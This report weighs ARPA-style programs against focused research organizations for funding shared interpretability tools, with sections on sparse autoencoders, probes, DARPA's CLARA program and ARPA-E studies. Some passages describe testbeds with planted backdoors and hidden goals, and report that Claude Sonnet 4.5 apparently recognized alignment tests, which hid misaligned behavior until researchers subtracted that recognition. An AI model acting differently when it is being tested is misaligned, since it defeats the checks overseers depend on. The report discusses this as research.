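# ARPA-style programs and focused research organizations as models for interpretability research

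## Interpretability's shared tools and the question of who should build them

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, mainly by studying the computation inside it. Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training data, but an automatic procedure produces the computation by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are good. Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that when a model summarizes a financial document, for example, nobody can say precisely why it chooses certain words over others.

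Much interpretability research depends on tools that many groups could share, such as catalogs of the patterns inside a model, test models with known secrets, and software for recording what a model computes. The main candidates to build them are ARPA-style programs, in which a government official pays outside teams to reach a stated goal by a stated date, and focused research organizations, which are nonprofits that each build one public tool or dataset and then close. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the US National Science Foundation made the choice between such forms a practical one when they launched AI Forge in June 2026.

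### What the tools are

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: split it into simpler parts, propose what each part does, and test whether the proposal is right. The first difficulty is choosing the parts. Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment in a text into a long list of numbers, called the activation vector. A feature is a pattern in those numbers that appears to stand for something a person can name. In the easiest case, the feature is a single neuron, which is one number in the list. Chris Olah, who led early work on image models, gives car detectors and curve detectors as examples in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Features joined by the weights between them form a circuit. Amodei describes an image model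 in which the car detector responds when wheel detectors in a lower layer are active.

Language models are less tidy. Most of their neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, because a model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that they train to undo it, by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. In a common version, with x for the activation vector:

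f = ReLU(W·x + b)

x̂ = D·f + c

The list f holds one strength per feature, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is an approximation of x built from the features. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …). The squared term penalizes a poor approximation, the sum penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

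Suppose a model reads "Perhaps it was a punk song about the Golden Gate Bridge" and one of its activation vectors is (2.1, 3, 3.9, 3). Real vectors have thousands of entries, and the numbers here are invented, but the three features are ones that Amodei names among Anthropic's findings. With the constant c left out, the SAE might give:

| Feature | Strength | Direction | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
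| Hedging or hesitating | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 0, 0) |
| Music that expresses discontent | 1 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 3, 3) |
| Sum | | | (2, 3, 4, 3) |

Every other feature in the set has strength zero. The sum differs from the true vector by (0.1, 0, −0.1, 0), which is the reconstruction error. The second neuron is also a mixture, two parts hedging and one part music, so anyone who interpreted it alone would be misled.

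An open dictionary is a published set of such features, together with the trained SAE or similar network that computes them, for an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that others can run it. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, by Amodei's account, but the company keeps that model's parameters private, so outsiders cannot use those features as an open dictionary. A dictionary also needs labels, since training yields only directions. At this scale, another AI system usually writes the labels by looking at the texts that activate each feature and describing what they have in common.

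A linear probe is a simpler tool. The researcher picks one property in advance, collects examples with and without it, and trains a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For hedging in the toy model above, the weights might be (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) with a threshold of 1. The example vector scores 2.1, so the probe labels the sentence as hedged. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An ROC-AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. A probe takes few resources to train, but it detects only the property the researcher chose.

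Neither instrument comes with known correct answers to check its results against, so researchers build testbeds, which are models whose hidden behavior or mechanism is known to their makers. Some testbeds contain a backdoor, a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a translation model might work normally until the text contains one odd word. Other testbeds have a hidden goal. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to extract it. The experiment was flawed because the investigators received a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could do part of the job with a clever text search.

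Tooling is the software used in interpretability research. A typical tool records the activation vector at one layer, lets the user add or subtract a chosen direction, and runs the rest of the model on the altered vector. Altering the vector this way is called steering. Anthropic once amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in a version of Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

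### Full understanding or useful understanding

Researchers disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering and now favored pragmatic interpretability, which means picking a concrete safety problem, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest method first. Days later, Leo Gao (2025), a member of OpenAI's interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, defended the older goal of fully understanding how networks work in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*.

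The DeepMind team's main example involves alignment tests that stopped working on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behavior, apparently because the model recognized that it was being tested. When an Anthropic team subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The DeepMind team concedes that the direction might also have contained misalignment-related content, so that subtracting it caused the bad behavior, but it doubts this happened. The team was also disappointed by its own year of SAE research. It had tracked how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations, but in hindsight could not say how useful a lower error was.

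Gao replies that methods that work for unknown reasons will stop working without warning, and that future systems may look very different from present ones. He compares full understanding to a proper debugger and the pragmatic methods to scattering print statements through a program. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His team now explains behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be legible, whereas the earlier group studied an existing model.

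The two camps want different tools. Gao wants small models with sparse connections, and stricter tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model. One such test replaces a feature's real activations with those its written explanation predicts, and checks whether the model still performs as well. He says every current technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Nanda's team at DeepMind wants data and infrastructure for problems that researchers have already run into on large, current models. It holds work on tiny models, or on models with planted behaviors, to a higher standard because the results may not carry over. A program that promised a dictionary with half the reconstruction error would therefore not interest the pragmatic camp, at least until someone showed that the better dictionary helped with a task. The two camps could probably agree most easily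 on hidden-goal testbeds, because Nanda's team regards them as tests of understanding itself, and ambitious methods could score as well on them as crude ones.

### Two forms of organization

An ARPA-style program is modeled on those of DARPA, which was originally called the Advanced Research Projects Agency. A program manager, hired for a limited term, chooses a goal and designs a fixed-length program to pursue it. The manager pays outside teams, called performers, to do the research, and can redirect or stop their work. Funding continues to the next phase only if the work meets go/no-go milestones, which are set in advance. A separate test-and-evaluation team may build the tests and score the results so that performers don't grade their own work. The last stage is transition, when the results are handed over to someone who will use and maintain them. In interpretability, a manager might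 pay five university groups to compete at finding hidden goals in test models built by a sixth group.

A focused research organization (FRO) instead brings everyone into one institution. *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine* (Rodriques and Marblestone, 2020) proposed the FRO as a stand-alone body, run like a startup, that would pursue one well-defined problem and then close. Marblestone later co-founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs. Its FROs usually have 10 to 30 full-time employees, $20–50 million, and three to seven years, according to *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025), which Marblestone wrote with three co-authors. An interpretability FRO might hire twenty people to build and label dictionaries for a family of open-weight models, publish everything, and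 find a permanent home for the result.

### The incentive argument

The case for either form starts from the claim that neither universities nor startups are rewarded for building shared tools, which Wu (2023) calls "neither profitable nor publishable" in *Focused Research Organizations*. For example, an open dictionary for a large model, with a website for browsing it and software that keeps working, needs engineers to collect the activations, train the SAEs, check the labels, and then answer bug reports for years. A university lab gets perhaps one paper from the first release and little from the years of maintenance, while its students need papers to get jobs. Rodriques and Marblestone add that academic credit goes to individuals, which makes a large engineering team awkward to run in a university. A startup can easily run such a team, but it earns no revenue from a tool it gives away,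 and a tool it keeps to itself or sells at a high price is no longer shared.

A shared tool can go unbuilt even when everyone agrees it is worth having. Suppose a shared feature dictionary costs $3 million and saves each of 60 research groups $100,000 of work. The field would gain $6 million, twice the cost, but any group that paid for the dictionary alone would lose $2.9 million. Each group does best if another one builds it, so they all wait. In general, this problem arises when the cost C is greater than the benefit b to one group but less than the total benefit to all n groups, or b < C < n·b.

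Interpretability already has a similar incentive problem. Gao argues that a researcher who adopts stricter tests of an explanation works harder for a result that looks no more impressive than the last paper's. His remedy is for the field to value rigor more. Another would be to pay someone to do the rigorous work, which could happen before the field's tastes change.

The argument's main promoters have a stake in it. Convergent Research exists to launch FROs, and the Federation of American Scientists, which published both Wu's article and the 2020 proposal, has worked with Convergent to assemble a database of FRO proposals. But the Convergent authors also write that most scientific work does not need an FRO. If the argument is right, someone should pay for shared tools, but a plain grant for research software would do that too. The case for an FRO in particular depends on the further claim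 that outside teams on contract keep the habits of the institutions that employ them. Rodriques and Marblestone believe this, so they expected a single team to stay better aligned than a DARPA-style program spread over many teams.

### What has to be true in interpretability

The argument applies here only if the tools are useful to many groups, cost more than one lab can pay, and are not already in adequate supply. None of these conditions is obviously met.

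Shared tools would have many potential users. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* alone has contributors from AI companies, nonprofits and universities, though it is less clear whether they would all use the same tool. Google DeepMind cut back its SAE research after concluding that the method, though good for discovering unexpected things inside a model, did not justify the field's level of investment. Tools also become outdated, because an SAE dictionary is specific to the model it was trained on and researchers keep moving to newer models. Nanda's team tries to learn within two weeks whether a research direction is working, which is hard to reconcile with an organization that fixes its purpose for three to seven years. Software that works across many models, or a method for producing new testbeds cheaply, would stay useful longer than any single dictionary.

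Some tools cost far more to build than others. A graduate student can build a probe or a steering direction, and Amodei encourages academics to join the field, arguing that many parts of it don't need huge computational resources. Dictionaries for large models cost much more. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, while Anthropic found 30 million features in a medium-sized one. If pragmatic researchers are right that cheap methods usually suffice, the field needs the expensive tools least, and the incentive argument is much weaker.

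AI companies have their own reasons to build these tools, and they sometimes release them. Google DeepMind, for example, has published dictionaries for some of its open-weight models. But Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries that pay a premium for explanations. A company with that plan has good reason to build good tools but less reason to share them. An outside funder therefore has to find out which tools are publicly available in a form other people can run, and whether anyone has promised to maintain them.

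## How an ARPA-style program works, and when it should work

A funder that wanted an ARPA-style program to build interpretability tools would hire a program manager before it had any proposals. With most research grants, a scientist first proposes a project, other scientists score the proposal (peer review), and the funder pays for as many of the best-scoring proposals as it can afford. The scientist is then largely free to change course. Fuchs (2019), in *ARPA*, contrasts funders on two points: whether ideas come from investigators or from an agency's mission, and whether investigators or program staff control the work once it starts. In an ARPA-style program, the agency sets the direction and controls the work, mostly through the program manager.

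DARPA's CLARA program is a convenient example because DARPA has published much of its design. The agency issued the call for proposals on February 10, 2026. CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which uses logic to draw conclusions from written rules. The goal in DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) is "high-assurance AI", meaning systems that can back their answers with a logical proof that a person can follow. CLARA therefore aims to build new systems that are explainable from the start, whereas interpretability tries to explain existing models. It is also a small program, with two years and a cap on each award. DARPA planned four years and no fixed funding limit for an earlier program on similar methods, according to Tel Aviv University's *DARPA (I2O): Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*.

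### Designing the program

DARPA's program managers stay at most four or five years (Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?*, 2020), so a new manager has to settle on a goal quickly. Managers talk to researchers and may pay for short studies to find out whether an idea is plausible. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office typically prioritizes such studies when outsiders send it ideas, and says that an ideal study helps a manager answer some of the Heilmeier questions. George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s, used these eight questions to judge proposed programs. The table paraphrases them and adds answers for CLARA, mostly from program manager Grosof's presentation to prospective teams, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026).

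| Heilmeier question | Answer for CLARA |
| --- | --- |
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Build AI systems that learn from data and can also prove their answers |
| How do people do it now, and what limits them? | Developers attach a separate reasoning component to a learned model, which gives weak assurance |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Logic inside the learning model itself, during training as well as use; a few systems of this kind already exist |
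| Who cares, and what would change? | Military planners, logistics staff, doctors and banks could check an AI system's reasoning |
| What are the risks? | Logic may not extend to enough kinds of machine learning, or may take too long to compute |
| What will it cost? | Up to $2 million per team |
| How long will it take? | Two years |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Performance targets for each of two phases |

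A manager with good answers needs little further permission. Benjamin Reinhardt writes in *Why does DARPA work?* (excerpted on Marginal Revolution) that there is only one official checkpoint before a program starts. A grant proposal usually has to satisfy a whole panel, and panels can be hard on unusual ideas. *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (2022), from the think tank IFP, cites studies in which federal funding decisions tended to be risk-averse even when the funder had a mandate to support innovative research. It also cites the former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar, who credits much of the model's success to putting the money and the research design in the same hands. IFP was arguing for independent research organizations, and Prabhakar's point supports an FRO just as well, because its director also controls both the budget and the plan.

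The drawback is that the program depends heavily on one person's judgment. CLARA's manager, Benjamin Grosof, has worked on logical rules for years, and in his slides he cites as evidence a 2015 banking regulation pilot that he helped write. By his account, it was about 1,000 times faster than the mostly manual methods of the time. A panel of machine learning researchers might have been less convinced, or might never have considered the approach.

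### Choosing the teams

The solicitation divides the work into technical areas. In CLARA, teams in Technical Area 1 develop new methods and write software to demonstrate them. Technical Area 2 produces a library with common data formats and interfaces so that their software works together (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*). No organization may work in both areas. DARPA gets around the lack of academic credit for shared software by paying for the library as a separate job.

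Teams could first send an abstract with one page of technical content, answering three of the Heilmeier questions, and had until April 17 to send a full proposal. CLARA falls under a broader call, DARPA's *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2025), which lists the selection criteria in order of importance: scientific and technical merit, contribution to DARPA's mission, and price. A peer-review panel would also consider merit, but DARPA judges it partly by whether the approach can reach the program's stated targets. The agency may fund any number of the proposals, including none. It aims to make awards under this call within 120 days of posting the solicitation, a period that excludes the months the manager spends designing the program. DARPA (2026) later moved CLARA's target award date to June 16, 126 days after publication, and the planned start to June 22.

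*Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) quotes the solicitation's funding limits. One team's award for both phases cannot exceed $2,000,000, including any share of the cost that the team pays itself. Ordinary milestones can account for at most $1,940,000, and the remaining $60,000 is for prizes at two hackathons. Spread over 24 months, $2,000,000 is about $83,000 a month, which has to cover computing as well as salaries. DARPA does not expect to supply AI models or access to them. An interpretability program on the same terms would suit teams working with small open-weight models much better than teams that wanted to train dictionaries for the largest models.

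Reinhardt describes a DARPA program as a high-risk combination of lower-risk projects. Suppose a program needs eight parts, each of which has a 75% chance of success, and that the chances are independent. The whole program then succeeds with probability

0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10

If the manager instead pays two teams to attempt each part, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 1 − 0.25² = 0.9375, and the chance for the whole program becomes

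0.9375⁸ ≈ 0.60

These numbers are invented, and the real gain would be smaller because two teams often fail for the same reason. But the example shows why a manager might pay for competing teams, and how each team can take a moderate risk while the manager takes a large one. A grant panel that ranks proposals one at a time has little reason to fund both teams in a pair. It might also miss that nobody had offered to do the eighth part.

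### Testing, paying and stopping

Scientists with grants mostly report their own results. In CLARA, a separate test-and-evaluation team validates the results against six measures, most of which get harder in the second phase or stay the same:

| Measure | Phase 1 (15 months) | Phase 2 (9 months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifiability | Full, with an error rate no higher than the best existing system's | Same |
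| Reliability of decisions, including unusual cases | Better than the best existing system | Same |
| Kinds of technique that one team combines | At least two: one learning, one logical | At least three: two learning, one logical |
| Computing time | Polynomial when producing answers | Polynomial in training too |
| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than the best existing system |
| Integration of all the teams' tools in the library | Test team's own scenarios | Same |

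"Polynomial" limits how quickly the computing time may grow with the size of the input, n. If the time is proportional to n², doubling the input makes the computation take four times as long. If it is proportional to 2ⁿ, which is not polynomial, doubling the input from 20 items to 40 makes it take about a million times as long.

The hackathons test whether the methods work together. The test team writes a scenario, such as choosing military targets under rules of engagement, and each Area 1 team tries to solve it with the shared library, which may include its competitors' tools. Only the best team receives the prize. When asked whether a winner-take-all prize was a good way to encourage teams to use each other's work, DARPA replied that the criteria might give credit for doing so, but that it wanted to keep the criteria simple. Teams also discuss the strengths and weaknesses of their approaches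 at six workshops.

The separate test team is not fully independent of the competitors. Grosof says it may start early and develop a general reasoning system for them to build on, so it would be scoring work based partly on its own. The competitors also propose their own application, datasets and benchmarks for comparison, and the test team then checks their results. When a prospective applicant worried that teams would tune their methods to the test team's scenarios, DARPA replied that the hackathons are only a portion of one of the six measures. That lessens the concern about tuning, but it leaves more room for a team to choose an application that makes its method look good.

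DARPA pays a fixed amount for each completed milestone. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, these payments depend on demonstrations, reports and attendance at program events. A team could therefore probably collect many of them even if its method fell short of a target. The more serious test comes after Phase 1, when DARPA may continue all, some or none of the work, depending on the results and the money available. That decision is planned for around September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether CLARA's design works. A typical grant has no equivalent decision, because the funder commits to the whole project and mainly expects a yearly report.

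Managers can also move money between teams while a program is running. Reinhardt thinks this is how they keep control, since a team that ignores the program's goal can lose funding to one that pursues it. CLARA's cap leaves little room to increase a successful team's award, so its manager mainly has the power to drop teams. The manager may rarely use that power, since Reinhardt reports that DARPA terminates only 10% of projects early. The risk of losing funding may still influence teams that keep it, though his figures cannot show how much.

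### Handing over the results

A grant-funded project usually ends with publications, and anyone who wants to use the results has to find them. An ARPA-style manager is supposed to look for a user before the program ends. If a team completes its whole prototype, the terms of CLARA's awards allow the government to give it a follow-on production contract without a new competition. Grosof's list of possible next steps also includes technical standards, a commercial community, and follow-on work with research, testing and training organizations, but he does not name an organization that has agreed to take the software.

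CLARA does try to make the software easy to adopt. DARPA says that teams should release their software and algorithms as open source, and it strongly prefers that they work on open data. David Almeida's *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works* (2026), written for a company that sells grant-writing software, adds that the preferred license is Apache 2.0, which lets companies use the code in commercial products. These terms would suit interpretability tools well because outsiders could legally copy and repair whatever the program produced, though someone would still have to do the repairs after month 24.

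### When the form should fit

Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, propose that the ARPA model suits mission-oriented research on a nascent S-curve within an inefficient innovation system. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, while the technology is "nascent", then fast, and then slow again as the technology approaches its limits. Early LED lamps, for example, were dim and expensive when ordinary light bulbs were already close to their limits. A company that wanted a better product the next year would have improved the bulb, although the LED had much more room to improve. A nascent technology may therefore need a funder who can accept poor performance for several years.

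"Mission-oriented" means the funder wants to solve a practical problem, which gives the manager a basis for choosing between projects. If the aim is to learn more about a subject, scientists are probably better placed than a manager to choose the questions. An innovation system is "inefficient" if promising work goes undone because of how researchers, companies and funders operate. Reinhardt's follow-up essay, *How can we enable more science fiction to become reality?*, gives the example of technology that involves too much research for a startup and too much engineering for academia. The incentive argument for shared interpretability tools is almost the same.

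By this theory, the case for an interpretability program depends on which tool it would build. If Google DeepMind's poor results with SAEs reflect a limit of the method, a program to improve SAEs would start near the top of the curve, where more money buys little progress. If the method is still immature, the program would start near the bottom, where poor results are expected. A manager would have to choose between these explanations before there was enough evidence to be sure.

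Another explanation for why ARPA-style programs work is that their managers connect researchers. *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (Fuchs, 2010) describes DARPA's program managers as brokers who talk to many groups, notice when some are unknowingly working on related problems, and bring them together through funding and workshops. A manager's support also signals to companies and other funders that a research direction is worth taking seriously. CLARA is a clear example of brokering, since machine learning and automated reasoning have largely separate research communities. Interpretability might benefit from a broker between the people who develop methods and those who test models for safety, but a manager would add much less where researchers already collaborate.

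In *"Special Forces" Innovation* (2013), Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel, who both held senior posts at DARPA, attribute the agency's record to ambitious goals, temporary teams and independence. They emphasize time limits, arguing that a fixed end date creates urgency and helps attract talented people. They are describing their own agency, so their account is useful mainly for explaining how time limits work. A manager who will leave in four years cannot build a permanent department and has a strong reason to abandon a project that isn't working. The proposal for ARPA-H, a health agency modeled on DARPA, also included limited terms for its director to maintain urgency, according to The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors*.

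Fixed terms have a drawback too. A manager who spends a year designing a four-year program will be in a fifth year when it ends, and DARPA's managers leave at about that point. A successor inherits a plan that someone else believed in, and the program has to look for a user around the time its manager is leaving. CLARA's two-year schedule makes a change of manager less likely, but it also gives teams less time to produce software that outsiders can rely on.

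### Objections and replies

People who admire DARPA often cite the internet, which grew out of a network the agency funded, and rarely mention its failed programs. Any agency that spent large sums for more than sixty years would have some famous successes. Defenders reply that a high failure rate is part of the plan. Reinhardt says only 5–10 in every 100 programs produce transformative research. If 5 succeed and the other 95 produce nothing, each success has to be worth at least 20 times the cost of an average program for the agency to break even, which seems plausible for something like the internet. But this argument doesn't show whether peer-reviewed grants would have produced as much with the same money, which only a comparison between funders can address.

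The reply is also weaker for a funder that can afford only one program. DARPA can average its results over a hundred attempts, but a single interpretability program would most likely fall short of a transformative result. The funder would have to settle for something more modest, such as a good testbed or a widely used software library, though such tools can still be worth their cost.

Critics also doubt that the model works without a customer. DARPA belongs to the same department as the armed forces, which can buy a new technology at a price that no ordinary company would pay. An interpretability program has no equally obvious buyer. Its manager can recruit users early, and AI companies and government testing bodies are reasonable candidates. Releasing tools as open source can also help, because users then don't need to buy anything. But publication alone shouldn't count as a transition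 to users, since a free tool may still have nobody responsible for maintaining it.

Milestones may also push researchers toward whatever is easy to measure. CLARA's teams must combine at least three kinds of technique in Phase 2, and a team with an excellent method that combines two might add a third just to pass. An interpretability program might set a target for SAE reconstruction error, a measure whose usefulness Google DeepMind's team came to doubt. The usual reply is that managers use several measures and apply their own judgment to the results. CLARA's six measures make it harder to pass by improving one number at the expense of everything else. Judgment also helps, but it makes the go/no-go decision less predictable for the teams, and it works only if the manager knows what a useful result would look like.

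### Conditions for a good fit

An ARPA-style program is a reasonable choice for an interpretability tool if most of these conditions hold:

1. **Goal:** Someone can state a practical goal in advance, along with a test that would show whether the program had reached it.
2. **Stage:** The technology is immature but has room to improve quickly, and there are several plausible approaches for teams to try.
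3. **Gap:** Universities, companies and existing funders are unlikely to do the work, or the researchers who would need to do it together are working apart.
4. **Manager:** A person with relevant expertise is available, controls the money, and can stay until the results have found a user.
5. **Testing:** A team with no stake in the methods can score them, and a better score would mean a more useful tool.
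6. **Transition:** A particular organization wants the result and has the means to maintain it.

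## What statistical studies of ARPA agencies show

DARPA's famous successes are weak evidence for the ARPA model without a comparison to other funders. Suppose DARPA ran 100 programs and 5 produced something transformative, while an ordinary funder ran 1,000 programs of the same size and 50 did. Both would succeed 5% of the time. Someone who studied only DARPA's five successes would find a strong manager and a deadline behind each one, and might conclude that these caused the success. To test that, they would also need to know how often programs with strong managers and deadlines failed, and how often programs without them succeeded.

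Breakthroughs are so rare that even a fair count of them would be hard to use. If the ARPA model raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, a researcher would need about 435 ARPA programs and 435 others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Researchers therefore measure more common outcomes that appear sooner, such as patents, papers and private investment.

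Most of these studies examine ARPA-E, an agency in the US Department of Energy that Congress modeled on DARPA and first funded in 2009. ARPA-E asks outside experts to score full proposals, but its program managers don't have to follow the scores. Researchers can therefore compare the projects that managers chose with those they would have chosen by following the scores. They can't do this for DARPA, which doesn't collect outside reviews.

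### Overriding the reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received from 2009 to 2015. An average of three reviewers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. If a program funded N proposals, Goldstein and Kearney called a funded proposal "promoted" if its average score was not among the N highest. For example, ARPA-E funded 9 of the 74 proposals in its program on electric-car batteries, so a funded proposal outside the top nine counted as promoted.

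Managers often overrode the ranking. Among 165 finished projects, 55% were promoted, compared with roughly 69% if scores had made no difference. An extra point in the average score raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, whereas strict ranking would have raised it by 47.

ARPA-E's managers also tended to fund proposals that at least one reviewer scored highly, even if another reviewer gave a low score. For example, they were more likely to fund a proposal with scores of 1, 3 and 5 than one with scores of 3, 3 and 3, though both average 3. They also favored proposals that reviewers called "creative", even after the researchers adjusted for the average score. That finding is less secure, because the researchers tested fifteen words and reviewers used this one in only 2% of reviews.

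The promoted projects did about as well as the others. The researchers checked for papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest, such as private funding, and ran 15 comparisons using different definitions of a low score. Only two showed a difference, both for projects that at least one reviewer had scored very low. These projects were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three outputs. But the estimates are imprecise. For papers, the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point disadvantage for promoted projects to a 9-point advantage.

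The managers may have known something the reviewers didn't, but the same result would appear if review scores didn't predict these outputs. In that case, managers could have ignored the scores at random and done no harm. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how the high-scoring proposals that managers rejected would have turned out, and ARPA-E has no results for projects it didn't fund. The paper acknowledges this limitation and discloses that Kearney also works as an investor at a firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies.

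The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which Congress required, reports that managers chose 49% of projects against the ranking. This figure doesn't independently confirm Goldstein and Kearney's findings, because the committee hired them as consultants and used their data. The report adds that the share varied from about 30% in one program to 91% in another. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one manager would do, which is a problem for a funder planning a single interpretability program.

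Evidence from outside ARPA-E is mixed on whether managers should overrule reviewers. The National Academies cite an experiment in which reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, which is a reason to let managers overrule them. On the other side, they cite a study of US medical research grants in which projects with worse scores produced fewer papers, citations and patents, and a study of hiring in which employees whom managers chose despite low test scores left their jobs sooner. ARPA-E's managers see the reviews before they decide, which is a reasonable response to this mixed evidence.

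### Changing and stopping projects

ARPA-E's managers meet each team at least quarterly and rate its project green, yellow or red. In slides for the start of a new program, ARPA-E (2024) still tells teams to expect quarterly ratings that may differ from their own assessment. In the agency's first six years, according to the National Academies, 55% of the ratings were green, 38% yellow and 7% red. A red rating meant that a project had missed a go/no-go milestone and might not recover, but about a third of red projects improved by the next quarter.

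Managers rarely stopped a project. The assessment counts 25 early terminations, but it gives the number of completed projects as 440 in one place and 234 in another, so the rate was either about 6% or about 11%. Managers changed plans much more often, adding or removing milestones in at least 45% of projects. The average project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its schedule by half a year. A missed milestone often led to a discussion of whether the target had been too ambitious, and managers might set harder milestones for a team that met its existing ones easily.

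In *Know when to fold 'em*, Goldstein and Kearney (2020) used the agency's internal records to examine these changes. Managers responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce short-term outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. For example, a three-year project shortened to two years would, on average, produce less than one planned for two years from the start. Goldstein and Kearney argue that managing projects this way lets a funder take more risk at the start, because it can limit its spending on the ones that go badly.

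This is plausible, but the comparison can't show that managers cut the right projects. A weak project would probably have produced little anyway, but a good project might also produce little if it lost its final year, when teams often write up their results. Nobody observed what the shortened projects would have produced with their original budgets. The managers also gave the ratings, so the ratings aren't an independent check on their decisions. A separate test-and-evaluation team, like the one in DARPA's CLARA program, would provide better evidence.

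The records also help assess the concern that short terms leave programs without their original manager. About 70% of ARPA-E projects changed managers at least once, and the National Academies found no link between a change and early termination or a poor final rating. Projects that changed managers were also more likely to file a patent application. That result may be misleading because the analysis adjusted for a project's planned length rather than its final length, and a project that received an extension had more time both to change managers and to file patents.

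### Patents and business results

The studies so far compare ARPA-E's projects with each other. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that the agency funded in 2010 with other young companies in a set of 1,287 US clean-technology firms. One comparison group was startups that ARPA-E had rejected but publicly encouraged, which suggests that they were among the better unsuccessful applicants. The researchers adjusted for each firm's age, technology type, and pre-2010 patents and venture capital.

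| Outcome after 2010 | ARPA-E startups, compared with similar firms | Rejected applicants, compared with similar firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents filed, to 2014 | About twice as many | No clear difference |
| Venture capital raised, to 2017 | No clear difference | About one-tenth as much |
| Acquired or listed on a stock exchange | No clear difference | Less likely |
| Survived to 2019 | No clear difference | Less likely |

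ARPA-E startups patented at about twice the rate of similar firms. This estimate comes from a regression coefficient of about 0.7, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' patent rates (e^0.7 ≈ 2). In the most closely matched comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.5 to 3.2, a fairly strong result for 25 companies.

The funded startups may have patented more because ARPA-E helped them invent more, or because it chose startups that would have invented more anyway. Before 2010, 56% of the funded startups had already raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected ones. The adjustments account for that difference, but not for qualities that a manager noticed and nobody recorded. The awards may also have increased patenting more than invention, since ARPA-E celebrates patents and its managers could encourage teams to file them.

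The business results are less discouraging than the table suggests. In the matched comparison, ARPA-E startups raised an estimated 1.9 times as much venture capital as similar firms, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.1, so the data can't distinguish a moderate disadvantage from a fivefold advantage. This uncertainty may partly explain the conflict with *Energy Department’s ARPA-E Program Jump-starts Next-Gen Clean Energy Startups* (2017), in which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said that ARPA-E firms went on to raise more private capital than other clean-energy startups.

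The result of the comparison with rejected applicants also has two possible explanations. ARPA-E's managers may have avoided companies that were likely to fail. Alternatively, companies that apply to ARPA-E may have riskier plans than most, and the awards may have brought the winners up to the average. Goldstein and colleagues say that only randomly assigning awards among eligible firms could settle the question.

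A larger study, *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy* (Goldstein and Narayanamurti, 2018), covers universities as well as companies. It compares ARPA-E's awards with similar ones from elsewhere in the department, using nearly 4,000 awards from 2010 to 2015. ITIF (2018) reports that ARPA-E projects were five times as likely to produce both a paper and a patent. They averaged 2.42 papers and 0.52 patents each. Congress created ARPA-E to work between basic science and product development, so its projects should be more likely to produce both, whether or not they are managed well. By then, the department's renewable energy office had also begun to copy ARPA-E's short pre-proposals and go/no-go decisions, which made it a less clean comparison group.

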